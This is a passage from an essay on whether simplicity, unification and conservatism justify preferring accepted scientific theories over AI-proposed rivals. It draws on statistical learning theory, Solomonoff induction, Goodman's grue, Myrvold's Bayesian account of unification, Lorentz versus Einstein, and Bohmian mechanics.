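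The VC dimension can be very different from the number of adjustable parameters. The waves y = sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but choosing a large enough value makes the wave wiggle fast enough to produce any labelling of sets of any size, so the class has an infinite VC dimension.

For a class with VC dimension d and a sample of m examples, the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its error rate on new examples is at most a constant times

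√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where δ is the chance that this guarantee fails. If δ is 5 per cent, ln(1/δ) is about 3. A class with d = 1 then gives 4 on the top of the fraction, and a class with d = 97 gives 100, so the more flexible class needs 25 times as many examples for the same guarantee. If d is infinite, there is no guarantee.

Sterkenburg (2023) drew a means-ends argument from this in an earlier paper with the same title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use a simple class of rules, whether or not the world is simple. But the guarantee is only that the chosen rule will be close to the best in the class, and a very simple class may contain no good rules.

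The 2026 paper extends the argument to people who don't know how simple a class to choose. They can arrange many classes in order of VC dimension and let the system use a more flexible class only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty. For example, there might be 100 classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, each containing the one before. If the best rule is already in class 25, the margin of error in the guarantee is a little over half what it would be for a system that searched class 100 without a penalty. If the best rule is only in class 100, the margin is about 2 per cent larger than it would be for that system.

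This is a good reason to build a preference for simplicity into a learning system, but it gives little help in choosing between two finished theories. The VC dimension is a property of a class of rules, not of any single rule, and a small class of very complicated rules has guarantees as good as those of a small class of simple ones. A rule here is also just a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two theories that make identical predictions count as the same rule.

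The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that arguments of this type concern passive prediction, whereas Occam's razor should help people find the true theory. He adds that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the conditions that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts both points as limits on the whole framework. He also acknowledges that the standard theory does not explain why large neural networks often predict well even when their class of possible rules is extremely flexible and nobody has added a penalty.

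### A contest between scientists and language models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* offers some evidence on whether simpler theories predict better in practice. It compares 25 language models with 13 senior scientists and 60 doctoral researchers. Each contributor predicted which features of an academic paper, such as the share of its authors who were women, were associated with discussing racial inequality in its title or abstract, and did the same for gender inequality. Each contributor received the two topics in random order.

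Each contributor drew a diagram of causes, wrote an explanation, and predicted which single features and which of the 78 possible pairs of features would have the strongest effects, including the direction of each effect. The researchers scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, 0 meant agreement no better than random guessing, and −1 meant that the predictions were the opposite of the results.

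| Task | Average score, humans | Average score, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 |
| Racial inequality, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 |
| Gender inequality, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 |

The language models did better than the humans on single features for gender and on pairs for race. There was no real difference on the other two tasks, and neither group beat guessing on pairs for gender. When the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the humans did better on single features for race (0.584 to 0.475) because their predictions varied more and gained more from pooling.

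The human theories were much simpler than the AI theories. Before the contributors saw the results, a typical human diagram had about five causal paths and two hidden variables, while a typical AI diagram had about seven and five. The AI explanations were also more than twice as long. After seeing the results, the language models made their theories even more complicated, but the humans did not.

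Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing their source and preferred the AI-generated ones. A language model rated the full set and also scored the AI theories higher. It gave higher ratings to theories with more causal paths, but those theories did not predict better. Readers of an AI's theory may therefore be impressed by detail that does not make it more accurate.

The researchers call the human theorists more parsimonious because their theories achieved more accuracy per path, hidden variable or word. This supports simplicity less than it seems to, because if extra paths make no difference to accuracy, dividing accuracy by the number of paths will always favour the theory with fewer of them. Within each group, contributors with simpler theories did not predict noticeably better than the others. The contest also measured only how well people and models predicted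 correlations, so it can't show whose account of the causes was true.

### Simplicity as prior probability

For theories with identical predictions, simplicity has to enter before the evidence does, through the prior probabilities. Bayes's rule for comparing theories A and B in the light of evidence E is

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right compares the likelihoods. Likelihoods can penalise a theory for leaving values to be fitted to the data, but if A and B give every possible observation the same probability, this ratio is always 1. No amount of evidence then changes how many times more probable A is than B.

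In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the best-known proposal for setting the priors. It treats a theory as a computer program that produces the data, and measures the theory's complexity by the length of the shortest such program in bits (zeros and ones). As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A theory 10 bits shorter than its rival therefore gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the prior probability.

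A related method, minimum description length, scores a theory by adding its length to the length of the data compressed with it. Theories with identical predictions compress the data equally well, so their scores differ only in the length of the theory.

In van Fraassen's example, the simplest theory is that the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Stating it takes no number, but stating a rival requires a velocity. If there are 1,024 possible velocities, specifying one takes 10 bits, so such a prior makes rest 1,024 times as probable as any one rival. But the 1,024 rivals together are as probable as rest, so the simplest theory can be far more probable than each rival without being more likely than not.

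*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* presents Solomonoff's approach as a single method for all problems of induction. If some computable rule generates the data, the method's predictions will eventually become correct. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that the preference for short programs explains this. The method succeeds in the long run because it gives every computable pattern some weight, and other ways of assigning the weights would also succeed.

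Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no computer can work out its sum over all possible programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of eventual success, which was the main reason for wanting the method. Real AI systems may still have a similar preference for simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes a resemblance between Solomonoff's method and the way neural networks favour simple patterns. If that is right, a network's theory may be simple because of the network's inductive bias, whether or not the world is simple.

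### How length depends on language

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's supporters answer with a theorem that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the language changes the length of every description by at most the length of the translator. For very long sequences of data, this fixed amount becomes negligible.

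But two particular theories have fixed lengths, and the constant can be larger than the difference between them. Suppose that the translators between two languages are each 20 bits long:

| | Accepted theory | AI's theory | Ratio of priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our language | 200 bits | 210 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the accepted theory |
| The AI's language | 215 bits | 190 bits | About 34 million to 1 for the AI's theory |

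Neither theory's length has changed by more than 20 bits, as the theorem requires, but the theory that was longer is now the shorter one. Real translation programs can be thousands of bits long. Sterkenburg points out that if people are free to choose the language, the difference in length between two descriptions can be any size.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same problem in ordinary words in the 1940s and 1950s. He invented the colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future time t₀, or blue and not observed before t₀. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped.

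| | Observed before t₀ | Not observed before t₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | Green | Blue |
| Bleen | Blue | Green |

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, although they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t₀. Which theory looks simpler depends on the language used to state it. The theory about green looks simpler to us because our definition of grue mentions a date. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define green, as grue if observed before t₀ and bleen otherwise.

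The same trick works on theories in physics. If a theory has two laws, A = 0 and B = 0, anyone can define a new quantity Ξ = A² + B². Squares are never negative, so Ξ is zero only when both laws hold, and the whole theory becomes Ξ = 0. A theory with a hundred laws can be reduced to one short equation in the same way. Scorzato notes that counting entities has the same problem, since anyone can define a new kind of entity that covers all the old kinds.

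An AI system might start from unfamiliar quantities without anyone intending a trick. The theory that describes the spring by a size A and an angle θ has a basic law that A never changes. In our terms, the same law is that x² + v²/ω² never changes. Each theory looks more natural in its own vocabulary. Dominitz and Manski (2025) observe in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that people differ enormously in what they mean by simplicity, and conjecture that superintelligent machines might differ too.

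If we measure the length of both theories in our own vocabulary, we give the accepted theory an advantage, because scientists developed much of that vocabulary to state it. Using the AI's vocabulary would favor the AI's theory. It is fairer to measure both theories in both vocabularies, including the definitions needed to connect each theory with measurements. If one theory is shorter both times, the result doesn't depend on which vocabulary we chose. If the order reverses, as it does in the table of bits, length gives us no reason to prefer either theory.

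### Scorzato's answer to Goodman

Scorzato thinks that measurement can break the symmetry between green and grue. A direct measurement gives a central value with a single unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take one, but no single reading is "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one".

Suppose that someone first examines a green emerald so close to t₀ that the clock can't show whether it was before or after. In our terms, the possibilities form one block, in which the stone is green and the time is close to t₀. In Goodman's terms, they form two separate blocks, because the stone is grue if the time was before t₀ and bleen if it was after. So the instruments measured colour and time, and someone calculated grue from them. Anyone who wants grue to be directly measurable must either accept less precise results or lengthen the theory by adding new measurable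 quantities.

Scorzato therefore requires every theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest formulation. This formulation can be in any language, but it must be logically equivalent to the original and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Ξ = 0 usually doesn't qualify because no instrument measures Ξ directly with the required precision. Scorzato considers one theory better than another if it is more accurate or less complex, and no worse in the other respect.

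He applies the same idea outside physics to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A supporter could shorten the theory by inventing the word "Ξ-people" for everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and asserting that Ξ-people rarely lie. But if scientists used this word everywhere in place of "people", every survey on any subject would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has records of this.

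This proposal suits a comparison between an AI's theory and ours because both have to account for readings from the same instruments. The AI's theory can use quantities that are unfamiliar to us, as long as the definitions connecting them with those readings count toward its complexity. The theory of the spring in terms of A and θ would have to include the formulas that give x and v.

The shortest formulation of a theory is hard to find. Scorzato admits that rewriting a real theory from scratch is often impractical, but argues that scientists can usually rely on ordinary scientific language because a radical rewriting is unlikely to make the theory much shorter. An AI's theory that uses new quantities might be an exception, since it may be an attempt at such a rewriting.

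Scorzato also does not argue that shorter theories are more likely to be true. He takes brevity as a working assumption and tests whether it reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree. If it does, that would show what scientists mean by a simpler theory and that they prefer such theories, but not whether they are right to prefer them.

### Truth and decisions

Some philosophers hold that simplicity is evidence of truth in its own right. Richard Swinburne called this an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle", meaning that it needs no support from experience or from any deeper principle. But the economist Charles Manski writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however people define simplicity. He argues that the world contains both simple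 and complex things, and that understanding elementary particles or single cells is not enough to understand the planets and animals they make up.

There is no agreed way to settle this dispute. Past successes of simple theories could support Swinburne only if people agreed on how to measure simplicity, so that they could count the successes, and assumed that the pattern would continue. If two theories make identical predictions, no future success could favour one over the other. A person who gives the shorter one a higher prior probability is therefore making an assumption that evidence can't correct.

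Manski's other objection concerns governments and doctors, who use theories to choose between actions. He knows of no work in the philosophy of science that shows whether picking the simplest theory leads to better choices. He criticises the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1953 advised scientists to choose among equally supported hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, while admitting that the choice was partly arbitrary. Friedman did not explain why scientists had to choose only one hypothesis when they could instead report what each plausible one predicts.

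Sterkenburg's guarantees show that simplicity has some value for decisions, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. They don't cover actions that change the conditions, such as a new treatment or an untried policy.

A testcross is an action of this kind for a plant breeder who has only crossed hybrids. A breeder who chooses the coin-flip theory because it has no hidden factors will expect more than twice as many round yellow seeds as the testcross produces. A breeder who follows Manski's advice will keep both theories' predictions and prepare for either result. If two theories made identical predictions about every cross, choosing the simpler one would not change the breeder's plans.

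## Does tying separate facts together count in a theory's favour?

Mendel's theory connects two facts that a breeder would otherwise have to measure separately: the share of round seeds when hybrids are crossed with each other, and the share in a testcross. Philosophers call this unification. It is easy to confuse with simplicity, but there is a better argument for treating unification as evidence of truth than there is for simplicity, because a theory that connects facts can turn out to be wrong about the connection.

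### What counts as unification

The philosopher Michael Friedman wrote in 1974 that science increases our understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept". For example, chemists once had to accept separately that squeezing a gas raises its pressure and that light gases leak through small holes faster than heavy ones. Both facts follow if gases consist of molecules that obey Newton's laws.

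Counting the separate facts a theory ties together is hard, because "All the planets move in ellipses" could be one fact or eight, one for each planet. Friedman tried to define precisely when two facts are independent, but Kitcher objected in 1976 that the definition ruled out some good explanations.

In 1981 Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a template with blanks. One of Newton's patterns is to list the bodies, write down the force on each, set force equal to mass times acceleration and work out the motion. Physicists can fill in the blanks with planets, tides or pendulums. On Kitcher's account, a theory unifies well if a few patterns lead to many conclusions. The patterns must also restrict what can go in the blanks, because otherwise a pattern like "God wanted it to happen, so it happened" would unify everything.

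Both accounts connect unification with understanding, but neither explains why a unifying theory is more likely to be true. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), offers an explanation. On this account, a theory unifies two facts if, supposing the theory is true, learning one of them tells us more about the other than it otherwise would. The basic quantity is the information that two facts e₁ and e₂ carry about each other:

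I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) × P(e₂))]

In words, this compares the probability of both facts together with what it would be if they were independent. The logarithm turns the ratio into bits, and the result is zero for independent facts. The degree to which a theory T unifies the facts is the information they carry about each other if T is true, minus the information they carry when we don't assume T:

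U = I(e₁, e₂ given T) − I(e₁, e₂)

Bayes's rule then connects U with evidence. If we measure support by the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies a theory's probability,

support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

Unification is therefore part of the support the facts give a theory, so we don't need to count it as a separate virtue. The result holds for any prior probabilities, so it doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

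### The cost of values left open

Suppose two quantities can each take ten equally likely values. One theory links them, so the value of the first fixes the second. A looser theory leaves both free.

| Probability of the observed values | Linking theory | Loose theory |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Second quantity, given the first | 1 | 1/10 |
| The pair | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| Five independent pairs | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000,000,000 |

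Neither quantity favours either theory by itself, but each matching pair favours the linking theory by 10 to 1. Over five pairs, the ratio is 100,000 to 1. The linking theory has this advantage because it allowed only 10 of the 100 possible pairs, while the loose theory allowed all 100. Any of the other 90 pairs would have refuted the linking theory.

Fitting both theories to the data hides this advantage, because each then reproduces all ten numbers and gives them a probability of 1. An AI's theory may well arrive already fitted. Myrvold recommends going back to the theories as they were before fitting. The loose theory has ten billion possible fitted versions and the linking theory has 100,000. If the two theories start out equally probable, and each theory's probability is divided evenly among its versions, the linking theory's version that matches the data starts out 100,000 times as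 probable as the loose theory's.

This penalty depends on how many different results a theory would have allowed, whereas Akaike's counts the adjustable numbers. A theory can also leave the link partly unspecified. If the link contains a constant that could take ten equally likely values, the first pair only reveals the constant, and the advantage across five pairs falls to 10,000 to 1.

The link must also come from somewhere other than the data. An incorrect link has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching five pairs by luck, so a program that tries a million incorrect links will find about ten that match, on average. Crediting an AI's theory with unification therefore requires knowing how many links the system tried.

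Newton's case for the law of gravity shows how a link works in practice. Newton calculated how nearly circular orbits behave if a single force from the Sun, proportional to 1/rⁿ, acts on every planet. With each revolution, the orbit itself turns by

360 × (1/√(3 − n) − 1) degrees

and a planet's year is proportional to r raised to the power (1 + n)/2. The same n appears in both formulas, so measuring how fast orbits turn also tells us how planets' years depend on their distances.

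| Force proportional to | Turn of the orbit per revolution | Year of a planet at 5.2 times the Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r | 105° backwards | 5.2 Earth years |
| 1/r² | None | 11.9 Earth years |
| 1/r^2.5 | 149° forwards | 17.9 Earth years |

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The orientation of its orbit hardly changes, and its year lasts 11.9 Earth years, as the law with n = 2 requires. A rival theory with a separate force for each planet could reproduce these numbers, but only by choosing the right exponent and strength for every force. Myrvold remarks that someone certain that the separate forces would perfectly imitate a single force would find it hard to say what made them separate.

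Someone could instead try to rescue the looser theory by adding the link as an extra assumption. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, uses coins to explain why this doesn't help. In his example, you receive two lists of ten heads and tails and find that they are identical. Both lists might report the same ten tosses of one fair coin, or they might report separate tosses of two fair coins. A third possibility is that there were two coins and their results happened to agree. In the table, the one-coin and two-coin theories start out equally probable.

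| | Relative prior probability | Probability of the lists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Two coins | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Two coins that happened to agree | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |

The theory with the added coincidence predicts the match as well as the one-coin theory does. But two coins would agree by luck only once in 1,024 trials, so its prior is lower by the same factor, and it ends up no better off than the plain two-coin theory. (Ptolemy's system contains an added link of this kind between each planet's small circle and the Sun, which Copernicus's system doesn't need.)

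All of these comparisons require the theories to have assigned different probabilities to the evidence before fitting. If the probabilities were the same, unification in Myrvold's sense favours neither theory. For example, van Fraassen's versions of Newton's theory differ only in absolute velocity, which doesn't affect the links between observable facts. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories are harder to compare because people disagree about what each would have led us to expect.

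### Lorentz and Einstein

Physicists in the late 19th century thought light was a wave in the ether. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so they expected light sent out and back along the direction of motion to take slightly longer than light sent the same distance across it. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference and did not find it.

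George FitzGerald and then Lorentz proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is their speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth would shrink by about five parts in a billion. Lorentz also introduced "local time", which differs from true time by an amount that depends on position, at first only to make calculations easier. After Einstein's 1905 paper, he accepted that moving observers' clocks would show local time.

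In the completed theory, motion through the ether slows clocks as well as shrinking rods, and moving observers who synchronise their clocks with light signals set them wrongly. Suppose a platform moves through the ether at 0.6 of the speed of light, with a clock at each end. At rest, it would be one light-second long (the distance light travels in a second), but its motion shrinks it to 0.8 light-seconds and slows the clocks to 0.8 of their normal rate. Observers on board set each clock to zero when a flash from the middle reaches it. The rear clock moves towards the flash and receives it first, so the front clock ends up 0.6 seconds behind the rear one. The observers then time light travelling from one end to the other.

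| | Rear to front | Front to rear |
|---|---|---|
| True time, according to Lorentz | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time that passes on a slowed clock | 1.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Difference between the two clock readings | 1 second | 1 second |

Their rulers have shrunk along with the platform, so they measure it as one light-second long. They conclude that light travels at its usual speed in both directions, and nothing they measure reveals that they are moving.

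Einstein's theory predicts the same readings but does not posit underlying true times. It starts from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers and that all of them measure the same speed for light. The shrinking, the slowing and the disagreement about which events are simultaneous all follow from these principles. In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski restated the theory as a geometry that combines space and time.

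Lorentz's 1904 theory still predicted a tiny effect when experimenters charged a moving capacitor (a device that stores electric charge), while Einstein's theory predicts none. The difference was too small for the apparatus of the time to detect. To make the predictions match, a supporter of Lorentz has to adopt Einstein's result that energy has inertia.

Lorentz's theory can't be dismissed as untestable. Critics often complain that he invented the contraction merely to explain away one experiment, and the philosopher Karl Popper once held that it had no testable consequences. But Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that a 1932 experiment could count as a test of it. Contraction alone, without the slowing of clocks, predicts an effect that the experimenters did not find.

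The historian of physics Michel Janssen has a better objection, which concerns a property called Lorentz invariance. A law has this property if it keeps the same form when we use equations Lorentz worked out to convert one steadily moving observer's measurements into another's. Lorentz proved that the laws of electric and magnetic fields have it. But the length of a rod also depends on the forces that hold matter together, and Lorentz had to assume that their laws have it too. As Janssen (2002) argues in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, Lorentz's theory left it an "unexplained coincidence" that the laws of fields and matter share this property. In Einstein's theory, every law has it because of the structure of space and time.

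Janssen made the argument earlier in a dissertation. In the part entitled *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, he accepts that the theories make the same predictions but still calls the objection a "knock-out argument". He compares the reasoning to the principle that we should infer a common cause whenever we can find one. He also credits Lorentz with a reasonable argument on the other side, that a field needs something to carry it.

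We can put the objection in Myrvold's terms with some invented numbers. Suppose there are five kinds of force, and in a world with an ether each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being Lorentz invariant. The probability that all five are invariant is then 1/100,000 under Lorentz's basic theory and 1 under Einstein's. If Lorentz adds the assumption that every force is invariant, the probability under his theory also rises to 1, but the theory's prior falls by the same factor of 100,000, as with the theory of the two agreeing coins.

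The weak point in Janssen's argument is the word "independent". A defender of the ether could say that all forces share a common nature that makes them invariant, and give this claim a reasonably high prior. For a while physicists hoped to show something similar by deriving all of physics from electromagnetism. But by 1906 it was clear that Lorentz's model of the electron needed a non-electromagnetic force to hold it together, so the laws of electromagnetism could not guarantee the invariance of everything else. Janssen's argument is therefore strong against Lorentz's own theory but weaker against ether theories in general, because Bayes's rule does not determine what prior a universal principle deserves.

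### What explains what

Janssen traces a property that all laws share to the structure of space and time. The philosopher Harvey Brown thinks this gets the explanation backwards. He thinks that rods shrink and clocks slow because of the forces inside them, and that saying spacetime has Minkowski's geometry only summarises how matter behaves when the laws governing it are Lorentz invariant.

In *Minkowski Spacetime and Lorentz Invariance*, Acuña sets out two of Brown's reasons. First, it is mysterious how spacetime could guide a moving body. A groove guides a ball by pushing on it, but spacetime is not that kind of object. Second, putting a geometry into a theory does not ensure that the theory's laws conform to it. Lorentz's theory, for example, combines Newton's space and time with Lorentz-invariant laws.

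Janssen (2008), in *Drawing the Line Between Kinematics and Dynamics in Special Relativity*, defends the usual view with three further examples, including the increase of an electron's mass with its speed. Lorentz explained each by particular forces, whereas physicists now treat them as kinematic, meaning that they are part of the normal behaviour of anything in space and time. Janssen claims that once physicists recognise an effect as kinematic, they can stop looking for its cause in the details of rods, clocks or electrons, but does not claim that spacetime pushes on anything.

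Janssen also objects that Brown, like Lorentz, leaves it a coincidence that every law is Lorentz invariant. Acuña finds this objection hasty, because Brown expects a future quantum theory of matter to explain why all the laws have this property, although physicists using present quantum theories assume it rather than derive it. In Acuña's view, neither the Minkowski structure of spacetime nor the Lorentz invariance of the laws explains the other, because they are two descriptions of the same fact.

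Myrvold's formula can't settle this dispute. Brown and Janssen both accept Einstein's theory, with the same laws and no ether, so any piece of evidence is equally probable on both readings. They disagree about explanation, and whether explanation should affect what we believe is a separate question.

### Whether a common origin adds support

In Janssen's examples, a theory usually both makes separate facts informative about each other and traces them to a common origin. In his later paper, Myrvold argues that only the first feature adds to the support the facts give the theory.

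Medical diagnosis separates the two. Suppose that one disease, C, can cause both a rash and a fever, while D₁ causes only the rash and D₂ only the fever. C makes each symptom as likely as the other two diseases do, and among patients with C the symptoms occur independently. A patient has both symptoms. The evidence then supports "the patient has C" and "the patient has D₁ and D₂" equally, although only C gives the symptoms a common origin. The choice depends on how common the diseases are:

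| | Patients with C | Patients with both D₁ and D₂ | More probable diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each disease affects 1 in 10,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | C |
| C affects 1 in 10,000, D₁ and D₂ 1 in 50 each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | D₁ and D₂ |

A doctor who always preferred the single disease would be wrong about most patients in the second case.

The philosopher Marc Lange disagrees, citing Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. On a rival theory, light does not come in packets but behaves by coincidence as if it did. Both theories make the observed facts equally informative about each other, yet Lange thinks the facts support Einstein's more because it gives them a common origin. Myrvold replies that the coincidence theory is implausible from the start, as the theory of the agreeing coins was, and that this low prior is enough to explain why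 we prefer Einstein's.

Myrvold also denies that theories that trace separate facts to a common origin always deserve higher priors, because a common origin can be implausible for other reasons. Ptolemy, for example, had what seemed to be good physical evidence that the Earth did not move, so he had reason to accept a coincidence between the motions of the Sun and the planets.

Peter Lipton gave explanation a more modest role. People are bad at estimating probabilities, so asking which theory best explains the facts can be a useful shortcut. Myrvold accepts this but adds that when the shortcut and the probability calculation give different answers, we should trust the calculation. A common origin can also be a good reason to work on a theory, because we would understand more if the theory turned out to be true. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid think Myrvold's account leaves something out.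 They examine whether the surprise of finding a unifying theory at all can count in its favour, and discuss cases where unification confirms a theory and cases where it does not.

Myrvold's argument can help someone compare an AI's theory with the accepted one. When the AI's theory traces many facts to a single new entity, that counts in the theory's favour only if some of those facts would have let us predict others.

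### Unification as an algorithm

Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, a paper first released in 2018, tried to automate unification. Their program observed a ball moving through simulated worlds, where different regions contained gravity, springs or electric and magnetic fields. It learned a small theory for each region, consisting of a rule for predicting the ball's next position and a test of where the rule applies. It then simplified the rules by reducing their description length, for example by changing 1.99999999 to 2. In one region with gravity, it found

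next x = 2 × current x − previous x + 0.010882

next y = 2 × current y − previous y − 0.007762

The unification step looked for rules of the same form across many regions:

1. The program calculated the length of each formula and grouped formulas of similar length.
2. It wrote each formula as a tree of operations, replaced the coefficients with blanks and kept the formulas that shared the commonest tree in each group.
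3. It compared those formulas position by position. Where a coefficient was the same in all of them, the program kept it. Where it varied, the program put in an adjustable parameter.

For the regions with gravity, this produced a "master theory" in which the coefficients 2 and −1 are fixed and the parameters p₁ and p₂ replace the last two numbers. Under this theory, the ball's acceleration is constant within a region but can differ between regions.

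The program solved 37 of 40 test worlds, where solving a world meant recovering whole numbers and fractions exactly and other constants very accurately. A version with no earlier experience solved 36, and an ordinary neural network solved none. The experienced program also learned faster at first, needing 15 passes through the data to reach a modest level of accuracy, compared with 83 for the inexperienced one. But unlike the inexperienced version, it could reuse any theory it had stored, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unification step contributed.

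The master theory is closer to unification in Kitcher's sense than in Myrvold's. The same pattern applies to many regions, and a new region of the same kind should again have the coefficients 2 and −1. But we can't infer anything about the values of p₁ and p₂ in one region from their values in another. Newton's theory does let us infer one value from another. A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so its acceleration should be 9.8/60², or about 0.0027, which agrees with the acceleration astronomers calculate from its orbit. A program that fitted separate parameters to the stone and the Moon would not capture this connection.

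Later work has often put less effort into finding connections of this kind. Fu and colleagues' MASS network is an exception, because its shared final layer had to work for every physical system. Shalyt and colleagues observe that the most prominent recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very well within one field without stating any laws. Researchers are now training single models on many kinds of scientific measurement, hoping the models will find principles common to different fields. For example, a model that had to predict both planetary orbits and the bending of light by gravity might find something like Einstein's theory of gravity.

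A model trained on two kinds of data may not have connected them, since a large network has room to store separate rules for each. The 19th-century philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory gains the most support when it explains cases "of a kind different from those which were contemplated" when people formed it. Researchers can test an AI's theory this way by fitting it to one kind of measurement, fixing all its parameter values and then checking its predictions for another kind.

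The AI's spring theory, which uses a size A and an angle θ, does badly on this test. In the accepted theory, we can measure the stiffness by stretching the spring with a steady force, and the mass by seeing how fast a push accelerates the weight. If the stiffness is 4 and the mass is 1, the weight must swing with ω = √(4/1) = 2. The AI's theory could fit all three measurements equally well if we added laws for stretching and pushing, each with its own constant, but we would still have to find ω by watching the weight swing. If that theory allowed ten equally likely values of ω, the observed swing would favour the accepted theory by 10 to 1.

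## Should the accepted theory keep its place because it came first?

When two theories do equally well on the available tests and neither unifies the facts better, scientists usually keep the one they already have. This policy, called conservatism, gives the accepted theory an advantage over any theory an AI system proposes later. Quantum mechanics is a good test case for the policy, because physicists have had a rival to the standard view since the 1920s and no feasible test can distinguish the two.

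### Particles guided by a wave

Both theories use a wave function, written ψ, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of a system's particles. Each number has a size and a phase, which is an angle. The wave function changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation. Under the Born rule, the square of its size, |ψ|², gives the probability of finding the particles in a particular arrangement.

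On the standard view, also known as the Copenhagen interpretation, the wave function is a complete description of the system. An electron usually has no exact position until someone measures it, and the measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one that fits the result. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle always has an exact position and the wave function never collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* sets out the extra law this requires, the guiding equation. For one particle without spin it amounts to

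velocity = (ħ/m) × the rate at which the phase changes with position

where m is the particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If an electron's phase makes one full turn every nanometre, the electron moves at about 730 kilometres per second.

The two theories describe the two-slit experiment differently. Physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, and the spots where they land on a screen build up into stripes. In Bohmian mechanics, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both and steers it towards one of the stripes. The wave and the electron's starting position entirely determine where it lands.

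Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, so its probabilities have to come from our ignorance of the particles' starting positions. If those positions follow the Born rule, their distribution keeps matching |ψ|² as the wave changes, because the guiding equation moves the particles at the same velocity as the probability flow in Schrödinger's equation.

For example, the wave of an electron left alone can have a bell-shaped |ψ|² that slowly widens. Under the guiding equation, every particle then moves outwards at a speed proportional to its distance from the centre. When the bell has doubled in width, each particle is twice as far from the centre as it was at the start.

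| | Spread at the start | Spread after the wave doubles in width |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 1 | 2 |
| Bohmian particles that follow the Born rule | 1 | 2 |
| Bohmian particles bunched twice as closely | 0.5 | 1 |

Measuring devices are also made of particles, so the same reasoning applies to an electron and a device together. If the device records its result in a position, such as that of a pointer, both theories predict the same probability for each result as the other does.

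The two theories are still not quite empirically equivalent. Loewer (1998), in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, points out that after a measurement they assign different wave functions to the combined system of electron and device, because the wave function collapses in only one of them. A further measurement on the combined system could in principle distinguish the theories, but nobody can identify that measurement exactly or carry it out.

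New auxiliary assumptions are also unlikely to help, although Laudan and Leplin relied on them in other cases. Loewer notes that both theories can cover everything, including instruments and observers, so nothing is left outside them to supply a new assumption.

### Cushing's argument

In *Quantum Mechanics* (1994), Cushing argued that historical accidents helped the standard view win, since a rival theory explains the observations equally well. Louis de Broglie presented the rival theory at a congress in 1927. Wolfgang Pauli raised an objection about collisions in which particles exchange energy, and de Broglie answered it badly and soon gave up the theory. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no theory of this kind was possible. Physicists almost universally accepted it, although its assumptions were unreasonable and de Broglie's theory was a counterexample.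 When David Bohm rediscovered the theory in 1952, most physicists ignored it.

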